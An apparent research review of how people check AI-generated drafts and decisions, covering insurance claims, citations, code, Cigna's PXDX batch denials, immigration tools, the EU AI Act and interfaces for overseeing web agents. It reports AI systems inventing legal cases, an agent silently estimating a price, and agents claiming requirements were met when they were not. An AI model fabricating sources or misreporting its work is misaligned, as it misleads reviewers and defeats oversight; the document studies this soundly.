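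For the insurer, which bears the full 60 minutes, a 4-minute correction raises the break-even chance only from 0.74% to 0.79%. A requirement that seems trivial to the organization can therefore remove most of the reviewer's incentive to check. This calculation applies to a self-interested reviewer, but many people will fix an error because it is their job or because they care about the patient. Passing corrections to a colleague would remove the burden from the person who decides whether to look, but the colleague would still have to do the work.

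*Bias in the Loop* also found that participants who were skeptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those with favorable views of automation tended to overrely on it. This fits the idea that reviewers look harder when they expect to find errors. However, the researchers did not randomly assign these attitudes, so the skeptics may have differed in other ways, such as experience or care.

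### Following a citation to its source

A reviewer can use a citation to find the evidence, but somebody still has to open the source. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers did not know the cases were fictitious, though searching for any one of them should have alerted them to the problem.

Academic peer reviewers do a similar task when they check whether a paper's references support its claims. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers in AI and human–computer interaction. The papers that peer reviewers read are not necessarily AI output, but authors increasingly use AI to write them, and several interviewees said invented references had recently made them more cautious.

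The interviewees did not check citations systematically. One said that in a paper with a hundred citations, only three to five might matter. They looked more closely at work that the authors used to justify their research or compare their results, and often skipped background references if the surrounding argument seemed reasonable. Some considered accuracy the authors' responsibility. One said they opened references mainly to learn something, not to check whether the references were right.

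The survey asked what made checking difficult. Participants could choose more than one answer.

| Difficulty | Share of 203 participants |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the exact statement in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 43.3% |
| Restricted access to the source | 40.4% |
| Unclear why the authors cited it | 36.9% |

More people had trouble finding the right passage than accessing the paper. A link to the first page of a 30-page article leaves most of the search to the reviewer. When Fang and colleagues asked an open question about what tools would help, 35.5% of participants wanted something that locates the supporting passage, which was the most common request. Only 3.9% asked for easier access to the sources, although another 13.8% wanted to see details of a reference by clicking or hovering over it.

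The survey relied on self-reports and did not record which sources the reviewers opened. People may give lack of time as a reason because it sounds better than lack of interest. Only about 3% of the invited researchers ended up in the sample, and those who care most about citations were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate how common checking is.

Participants who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking a larger share of them, contrary to the usual view that trust discourages checking. This may be because people who think citations are important both trust them and check them, or because checking gives people more confidence in what they find. The survey data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

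Skipping most references can be reasonable if the only concern is whether they exist. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis that found invented references in about 300 of 17,000 papers from leading conferences on language technology. If each of those 300 papers had one invented reference and every paper had 80 references, about one in 4,500 references would be invented.

A real source that does not support the claim is harder to detect, and may be more common. In 1980, a short letter in a medical journal reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotics. Later authors often cited it as evidence that opioids were not addictive. According to research cited by Fang and colleagues, fewer than 20% of those citations acknowledged that the letter concerned only hospital patients. A reviewer who checked only that the reference existed would have found nothing wrong.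 She would have had to read the letter, which is only a few sentences long, and compare it with the claim.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked about AI summaries more directly. They built CoSLR, a system that helps researchers search for papers, analyze them and write a literature review, pausing at three points until the user approves its work. After trying it for about 15 minutes, 63 students, researchers and software professionals rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

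On a scale from 1 to 5, 22 people (34.9%) rated their trust at 4 or 5, another 22 at 3, and 19 at 1 or 2. Self-identified researchers did not differ detectably from the rest. Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept the output unchecked. That interpretation goes further than the question, which was about trust and not about what people would do. A researcher might trust a summary and still open the papers before putting her name on the review.

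Participants who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more, although the link was modest (a correlation of 0.30). None of them completed a full literature review, so they were estimating the savings. Some of those savings may depend on not checking, because a researcher who has to read every paper behind the tool's report may lose most of the time she expected to save.

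### Reviewing code written by AI

In software, a reviewer typically sees a *diff*, which shows the changed lines. The evidence she needs may be in other files that use the changed code, in the tests, or in the record of what the AI did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer looking at a short diff from an AI agent after all the tests have passed. She may be unable to tell whether the tests covered the behavior that matters or whether she has seen the riskiest decisions.

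Jarmak reports 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its attempts. With an error rate that high, even a slow lookup would usually be worthwhile. However, these figures don't measure how many of the models' mistakes a human reviewer would catch or which files the reviewer would open.

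Reviewers may be unable to look up some of the evidence. In the large organizations Jarmak has in mind, code is spread over many repositories, no one person has access to all of them, and running every test on every change can take too long. Neither the AI nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer depends on what other tools have recorded. If nobody kept the output of a failed test, she can't look it up. Jarmak adds that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed. Telling her to concentrate harder would not make that evidence easier to find.

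For programmers, running the code is also a good substitute for some lookups. A failing test shows that something is wrong without anyone having to read the rest of the system. The claims reviewer has no equivalent, since she can't send the rejection and see whether it was correct. But like the analysts described earlier, programmers may wait until something looks off before looking anything up, and nothing looks off when code runs and produces a plausible number.

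### Case histories and rules

There is much less evidence on the other two lookups in the knee claim. In the maze, fact-checking and financial-brief experiments, the answer depended on the maze, facts about the world or company accounts. No earlier decision could change the answer, and participants did not have to find out which version of a rule applied. The opioid studies are closer to checking a patient's history, but the doctors in them were making their own decisions, not reviewing an AI's.

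The closest evidence on whether reviewers look up rules is the survey by Fang and colleagues. Of the 203 participants, 188 said that they looked at the reviewer guidelines before reviewing a paper. These are self-reports, and reading guidelines before starting is different from consulting them when a difficult case comes up. Half of the 188 said that the guidelines they had seen did not explicitly mention checking citations, and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Participants who were more familiar with the guidelines reported checking more citations. The guidelines may have encouraged this, or careful people may be more likely to do both.

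Results about sources may not apply to rules. Reviewers may look up familiar rules less often than sources because they can rely on memory. This is a prediction from the memory experiments, and none of these studies measured it.

Case histories pose a different problem, because the AI's draft may omit evidence without indicating that it exists. The draft about the knee mentions the physiotherapy and the twelve-month exclusion, so a reviewer who checks it claim by claim will open the medical record and the policy. It does not mention last spring's letter promising to cover the operation, so she could check every statement against its source and never open that letter.

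## Which shortcuts appear when organisations review AI decisions every day?

Researchers can make a check harder in an experiment while keeping everything else the same. At work, the employer also decides how many cases a reviewer gets, how to judge her work and which verdict takes more clicks. These decisions can make approving a case much easier than checking it, even when the evidence is not hard to reach.

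### Signing denials in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna had introduced more than a decade earlier. Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and a computer compared claims with the list. If the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

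Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators said they expect that doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy, which are two of the three lookups in the knee claim. Former Cigna doctors said they signed PXDX denials in batches without opening a file, and one said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases.

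These claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and processing an ordinary denial could cost about as much. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said it had been cheaper to pay such claims than to review them. Paying without looking was reasonable under the lookup rule, because the check cost more than it could save. With PXDX, claims were still decided without anyone opening the file, but they were denied instead of paid, so the patient bore the cost of a mistake.

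One patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

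Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand whether they were right or wrong, and the company would learn little about its error rate from appeals.

In May 2023, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents about PXDX. The committee's chair pointed out that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of requests for treatment, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, as ProPublica reported. These figures don't measure PXDX's error rate, because they concern a different kind of decision and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

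Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. But it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two Cigna members later sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims in the "thorough, fair, and objective" way that state rules require. According to The Hospitalist, court records in the case contain the same average of 1.2 seconds.

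The internal documents and the former employees' accounts support each other, although some employees spoke anonymously and it is unclear how many claims the system approved. If the accounts are accurate, the process did not require doctors to open the file, and the scorecard rewarded speed. A slow record system was therefore not the main problem, and faster access would have given doctors little reason to read the file. PXDX matched claims against a list and did not write a persuasive letter, so the case is evidence about how people approve automated decisions in general, not about how they read AI-generated text.

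### Explaining only a rejection

Even if reviewers consider each case separately, one verdict can take more work than the other. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the tool applies "business rules" to its records and recommends which action officials might consider next. The aim was to give staff more time for casework by sparing them the search for the next case.

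In November 2024, the Guardian reported on training manuals for IPIC that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. According to the newspaper, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, but not why they accepted one. The manuals are evidence of what the tool required, but not of how often officials accepted a recommendation just to avoid writing an explanation.

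A required explanation discourages checking in the same way as a required correction. For an insurance reviewer who has a direct link to the policy terms and bears 5 minutes of the loss, the break-even chance of an error was about 9%. If she also has to spend two minutes explaining every draft she rejects, it rises to about 15%:

0.4 / (0.9 × (5 − 2)) ≈ 0.15

If approvals also required a two-minute explanation, the figure would fall back to 9%, because she would have to write one either way. But she might paste the same sentence into every approval. The insurer could instead drop the explanation for rejections, but it would lose a record of what the AI got wrong. A one-click list of reasons would keep some of that information with less effort.

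Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second tool that the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. It challenges the large-scale processing of migrants' personal data. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawful use of the tools. The complaint is one side's legal argument, and whether the processing is lawful is a separate question from whether officials check the recommendations.

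### More drafts than reviewers can check

Reviewers can also run out of time. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) describes staff who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on subjects they don't know well. They send it to an expert, who may need hours to read, correct and rewrite it. The expert takes responsibility for the final version. Some experts said they sometimes had to "let it go" because they couldn't keep up.

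Tate and Yang say the person creating a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed these shares. The reviewer's share can rise even if each review takes no longer. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If writing now takes half an hour and reviewing still takes two hours, the reviewer does 80% of the work. This becomes a problem when the writer uses the time saved to send the reviewer more reports.

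Their article is an opinion piece based on an industry panel and conversations with organizations, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it describes how review could get worse over time. Overloaded experts burn out and resign, and organizations may replace them with junior staff who are more willing to trust AI output and approve it quickly. A senior manager at one company said it wanted to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

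Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on reviewers' time as

V × L ≤ C

*V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time each takes to review properly, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. (In the lookup rule, *L* is the loss.) When *V* × *L* is greater than *C*, reviewers must leave some items unchecked or check each less thoroughly.

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to check insurance claims, and a full check takes nine minutes. If she receives 60 claims a day, she has time to fully check only 40. An interface that cut access time by three minutes per claim would let her check all 60.

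That improvement may not last. If the number of drafts grew by 30% a year from 40 a day, she would reach 60 after about a year and a half, since

ln(9/6) / ln(1.3) ≈ 1.5

Naito argues that hiring reviewers or speeding up each review only delays when reviewers run out of time, unless their capacity grows as fast as the work. Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review instead. The model is theoretical and has not been calibrated with data from real institutions. It is also meant for settings such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. An insurer's claims come from its own policyholders and may grow more slowly, but the insurer could still increase the reviewer's workload by having the AI draft more kinds of decisions.

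Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. When promotions reduced the hours examiners could spend on each application, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This search is a lookup, so the finding matches the knee claim more closely than an account of feeling overworked does. The research did not concern AI output, but patent offices may soon face more of it. In December 2025, patent applications in Japan reached 82,188, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

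### When checking uses up the savings

An organization that buys an AI system to save time may not have planned for the time it takes to check its output. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that lawyers underestimate this time. As Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* recounts, he reasons that an AI system's net value is the time and money it saves minus the cost of verifying its output. He argues that this net value will often be negligible, because courts and clients demand such accuracy that lawyers have to verify anything important. He calls this the *verification-value paradox*.

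He bases the argument on two weaknesses of language models. The models learn patterns in text instead of facts, so they can invent cases, and lawyers can't see how the models reach their conclusions. He doubts either problem will be solved soon, and says automated checking tools may have the same weaknesses.

In an example from Above the Law, an AI system does legal research that would take a lawyer ten hours and produces 25 citations. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point the AI cites it for, which could take eight hours or more. If checking takes eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation, she saves at most two hours, and at 24 minutes per citation she saves no time.

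But if she only confirms that each case exists, at perhaps a minute each, she finishes in 25 minutes and appears to have saved more than nine hours. A firm that expects savings that large is in effect expecting her to skip the reading, even if its policy requires her to verify everything.

These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on how the lawyer would have spent the original ten hours. She would have to read the important cases even if she did the research herself, so the AI can't save much time if reading took up most of those hours. It could save a lot, even with every citation checked, if she would have spent most of them searching for cases and drafting. Yuvaraj's argument is also weaker for low-stakes work, such as a first list of cases to consider, where a mistake does little harm.

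### Choosing what to check

In 2025, Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which twelve experts with grading experience in their field reviewed 82 AI-graded exam answers in twenty minutes. The experts described how they would choose which answers to check when they couldn't check them all. Most began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. One participant blamed the page layout for this, saying the answers looked like those in exams the participant had graded before, which brought back old habits.

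After trying the task, participants favored checking only some of the answers, but they had different ways of choosing them:

- answers with full marks, no marks or unusual content, because they expected the AI to do worse on these
- cases where too few points from the AI would make a student fail
- answers that were easy or fun to check.

Graders who choose the easiest answers to review consider only the effort. The lookup rule also includes the chance of error, which may be higher for unusual answers, and the size of the loss, which is larger when a student is wrongly failed. These graders can complete many reviews and still miss the mistakes that matter most.

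Participants' feelings about the grades also affected their reviews. One focused on answers with full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another preferred to look for students whom the AI had graded too harshly, and thought that extra points did no harm. A reviewer with that attitude may overlook errors in the students' favor even when the model solution is beside the answer.

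The groups then designed their own review screens on paper. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and included only a button to finish the task. This design could stop reviewers from regrading everything, but it also resembles Cigna's batch approval. Whether it is a shortcut depends on what the reviewer examines before pressing the button. One of the two groups also separated finding errors from correcting them, which would give reviewers one less reason to avoid finding errors.

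Faas and colleagues studied how the experts approached the task but did not report how many grading errors the experts caught, so we can't tell from the workshops which strategy works best. Each group reviewed answers only once. People who review answers every day might get better at choosing them or settle on the easy ones.

### When the evidence is already on the screen

In a 2026 study by Faas and colleagues, eight university tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations for three months as part of their normal jobs, which makes the study a better guide to everyday review than a single workshop. The tutors had nearly everything they needed on one screen. They read each conversation and entered their comments in the same interface, and had no outside records to consult. If friction were the main cause of poor review, people working this way should have few complaints.

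The tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to choose how they worked. But in the second workshop, after twelve weeks, all eight described the task as repetitive and worried that they couldn't see what their comments achieved. One tutor said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors brought up the task less and less in the weekly staff meetings as the semester went on.

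Some of the tutors' complaints concern the interface. They had to read long conversations in full and write similar comments repeatedly. They suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover them all, or giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when no explanation was needed. These changes would make it easier to respond but wouldn't make it easier to find evidence.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

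| Change | What it did | Tutors' response |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by criteria such as length | Most valued the control, but the task was still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post conversations for the others to discuss | Gave them a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | One tutor valued it but wanted it more often |
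| Save for later | Let tutors set conversations aside | Little discussed; one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Sent a student a message, with no way to reply | Some used it to intervene more directly |
| Change to the AI | Used tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions | Tutors still doubted that their comments mattered |

Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after these changes, and the eighth gave the same rating. The assistant changed at the same time as the interface, so the improvement can't be credited to the interface alone. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new version.

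The filter may make review more interesting without making it more effective. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If all eight tutors reviewed the required minimum of five a week for twelve weeks and never chose the same conversation, they would cover 480, or fewer than one in five. Tutors who pick the most interesting conversations could miss an error that keeps appearing in dull ones. A random sample would give a better estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong, though it would be more boring to review.

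The tutors also had a problem that links could not fix, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The insurer's reviewer can look up whether a policy has a six-month or a twelve-month exclusion, but the tutors had no such rule to consult. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but somebody in charge has to set it.

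The study therefore suggests that removing lookups is not enough to keep people engaged, since repetition and invisible results can weaken their motivation to do the job well. It can't show what share of poor review is due to friction, because the researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors missed or compare this interface with one that made evidence harder to reach. A claims reviewer could face both friction and weak motivation. A direct link to the record would make each check quicker, and telling her which of her rejections patients had successfully appealed would show her whether her checks made a difference.

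### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law partly governs the design of review screens. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include systems for assessing students. Naito summarizes it as requiring that people be able to monitor a system's operation and to detect and address anomalies. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard the output, and stop the system.

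Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". It does not set a maximum time for reaching a source, require approval to take as much effort as rejection, or limit how many cases a reviewer handles. Naito objects that oversight rules of this kind presuppose that reviewers have enough time, however much output there is. Even if a provider put a link to every source on the screen, the organization using the system could still give its staff fifteen seconds per case. Article 26 requires that organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no numerical limit on caseloads either.

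These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as grading, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but does not mention decisions on claims, so a private insurer's draft rejecting a knee operation may fall outside Article 14.

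## Does putting everything on one screen solve the problem?

The reviewer has to leave the review screen three times to check the knee claim. The insurer could put the medical record, the letters and the policy terms on that screen. Clinicians in Minnesota searched the prescription database far more often once they could open it from the patient's record, so she would probably look things up more often too. But she might not catch more wrong drafts, because she would still have to read what is on the screen and notice where it conflicts with the draft.

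### What each design removes

To check a draft against a source, the reviewer has to realize there is something to look up, open the right system, find the document and the passage, read the passage and compare it with the draft. Each common design removes only some of these steps.

| Design | What it removes | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Side panel with the source | Opening the record system and finding the patient | Find the passage, read it and compare it with the draft |
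| Link to the exact passage | Searching within the document | Read the passage and enough of the text around it to judge it |
| Case history fetched automatically | Searching for earlier letters, and having to think of them | Notice which letter matters |
| Applicable rule beside the case | Finding the policy and the clause | Confirm that the rule applies to this case |

Fetching the history automatically is especially useful when a draft leaves something out. If the screen lists all letters about the knee, the reviewer can find last spring's promise even if they didn't suspect it existed.

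The lookup rule gives a rough idea of what the exact passage is worth. With a link to the policy terms, a reviewer who counted only her own 5 minutes of loss had a break-even chance of about 9%. Suppose the screen shows the deciding clause and she can read it in 5 seconds, or 0.083 minutes. The break-even chance falls to about 2%:

0.083 / (0.9 × 5) ≈ 0.019

This assumes the software shows the right clause. If it shows the wrong one half the time, the check reveals only half as many errors and the break-even chance doubles to almost 4%.

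### Placing together what people must compare

The usual argument for a single screen comes from Wickens and Carswell's *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (1995), which holds that designers should place displays close together when people need them for the same task or mental operation. A reviewer comparing a date in the draft with a date in the record can glance between them if they are side by side, but must remember one while she looks for the other if they are in different systems.

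The less familiar half of the principle is that when a task requires attention to a single item, people do better if that item is separate from everything else, as Andre and Wickens explain in *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989). They cite experiments in which people responded to a letter in the middle of a display. Neighboring letters that called for the opposite response slowed people down, and closer letters slowed them more.

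Besides placing two items near each other, a designer can create proximity by giving them the same color or format, or by merging them into one object. For example, an aircraft's attitude indicator uses a single moving horizon to show both pitch and bank. An insurer could similarly draw the exclusion period and the treatment dates on one timeline, so that the reviewer could see at once whether they overlap. She would still need to check the record to find out which knee was treated.

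Andre and Wickens tested color and distance in three experiments. Participants watched a display of flight readings and either combined several readings to predict whether the aircraft was likely to stall or recalled a single reading. Color worked as the principle predicts, but distance did not. Performance in both tasks depended most on how close the relevant readings were to irrelevant ones. Documents take longer to read than flight readings, so the result may not carry over directly, but it suggests that a designer should consider what else is on the screen as well as whether the record is next to the draft.

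### Linking a summary to its source

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links from phrases in AI summaries of doctors' notes to the exact passages in the notes. The summary and the note appear side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching words in the note. An invented claim may have no link, or may link to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, the summary mentioned tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage only described her hypertension as stable.

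Twenty people, most of them recruited through a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about the notes with and without the links.

| Summary | Correct answers without links | Correct answers with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained an error made by GPT-4 | 12.5% | 70% |
| Verified by medical experts | 75% | 90% |

The improvement with the verified summaries was not statistically significant. People also answered faster with the links.

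This is a large effect for such a simple design, but part of it came from the questions, which directed participants to points where the summary and the note disagreed. In practice, nobody tells a claims reviewer which statement to doubt. The notes were also short, typically around 300 words, while a real patient's record can run to a thousand pages or more.

The links can be wrong. A language model made them by splitting the finished summary into statements and matching each one to the note, so a link shows where support might be, not how the AI arrived at the statement. Medical experts checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect, largely because of errors in the summaries. Checking and correcting one summary with its links typically took an expert 10 to 25 minutes, which is too long for an insurer to spend on every insurance claim.

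### Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

Organizations that use a second AI to check the first one's work have to decide how much of that check to show the human reviewer.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared ways of showing people an AI checker's output. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence level. In ten experiments with about 72 people each, workers saw different parts of this output or none of it.

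The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. Its verdict was right for only about 60% of these. Search results with selected quotations raised the workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other version improved it significantly. Splitting the results by whether the checker's verdict was right helps explain why.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
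|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

(The split figures imply an overall accuracy of about 67% without help instead of 69.3%, so the size of the improvement is slightly uncertain.)

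The reasoning and verdict led workers toward the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the checker had sometimes found good evidence and misread it. Search results without selected quotations made no difference, and Jain and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored them. Reviewers may also ignore a side panel that contains an entire medical record, even after opening it.

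In a later round, the quotations no longer helped significantly with the difficult sentences, and the version with the reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate than no help. By then the workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

Jain and colleagues also let the AI decide the sentences where it was confident and took a majority vote of workers on the rest. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Adding workers raised this to 89.3% when they were unaided and 91.3% when they had quotations. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again in the round with quotations, and practiced workers later reached 90.3% without any help, so some of the apparent benefit of the quotations may have come from practice.

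For the insurer, these results favor showing the physiotherapist's note without an AI's explanation of why it justifies a rejection. An experienced claims reviewer may not need help judging the note. But she has to use a slow record system to find it, whereas the workers could search the web themselves, so fetching it for her could remain useful even after years of practice.

### A clearer display that made people more confident

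Checking is harder when an AI agent has carried out a task in many steps, such as visiting a series of websites. The agent's log may contain everything a reviewer needs and still be too long to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve the display of such a log in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and records its actions in text and screenshots.

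In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the existing display. Even with their help, the agent made errors in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten tuna recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Participants found the log wordy and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

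The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written answer had citations linking its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that a family buying museum memberships would not bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
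|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Relying on this is risky because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. Yet without an overview of the process, participants felt lost, and those using the specification went back to the original log more often.

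For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half the answers were wrong.

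| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the original. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The difference came from the right answers, since participants rejected two of them with the original interface and none with the new one.

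With so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and time include zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes it, at 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations. The time saving and the extra confidence are therefore uncertain, and there is no sign that the new interface helped people notice more errors.

The check marks may have contributed to the extra confidence. They reflected the agent's own account, so participants saw a green check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Some participants also checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

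Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. When people make less effort, the links might help more than they did in the study, but people might also rely more on the check marks.

### When the AI selects the evidence

An excerpt can be accurate and still mislead. If the AI that drafted the knee rejection letter also selects the evidence, it may quote the physiotherapy dates and leave out the line that names the other knee. The reviewer would see that the quotation matched the draft and approve the letter.

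*VArify* describes a remedy that lets people inspect and change the search. The system answers questions using a database of facts drawn from more than 155,000 food-science papers, and displays the facts it retrieved as a graph beside the chat. In a preliminary study with a simpler interface, participants tended to read the AI's answer and then look for entries that matched it, so the new system shows a summary of the evidence before the answer.

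Six food researchers tried it. One was puzzled by how little the system had found about heart disease, and discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After correcting the term and rerunning the search, the researcher got results that made much more sense. The same researcher doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that scientists had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experimental treatment.

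Both discoveries depended on the researcher's own knowledge. *VArify* acknowledges that if the system doesn't retrieve a fact and the user doesn't know it, nothing on the screen reveals that it is missing. An AI also writes the summary of the evidence, and that summary can leave something out too. The study did not measure accuracy. Two participants sometimes overlooked the checkbox that revealed the answer.

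The insurer could avoid part of this problem by having software fetch every letter about the policyholder from the past two years, regardless of what the draft says, instead of letting the AI choose the letters. The reviewer would have more to read, but the letters would include last spring's promise.

It could also ask a separate AI to search for evidence against the draft. Jain and colleagues tried something similar, showing workers one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This avoided overreliance but did not improve accuracy. It was not a strong test, because workers had twice as much to read as in the next longest version and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Since quotations worked better than reasoning in the other experiments, opposing documents may be more useful than opposing arguments.

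### When a source reassures people who don't read it

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations picked at random from those for other people's questions.

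Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation had about the same effect as five. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, and when they had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference).

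However, people checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. A check meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, not reading the page. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Even the relevant citations had not contributed to the answers, because the researchers found them through a web search after the chatbot had responded. A commercial system could do the same, and its users would see a numbered source beside each statement without knowing that the AI had never used it.

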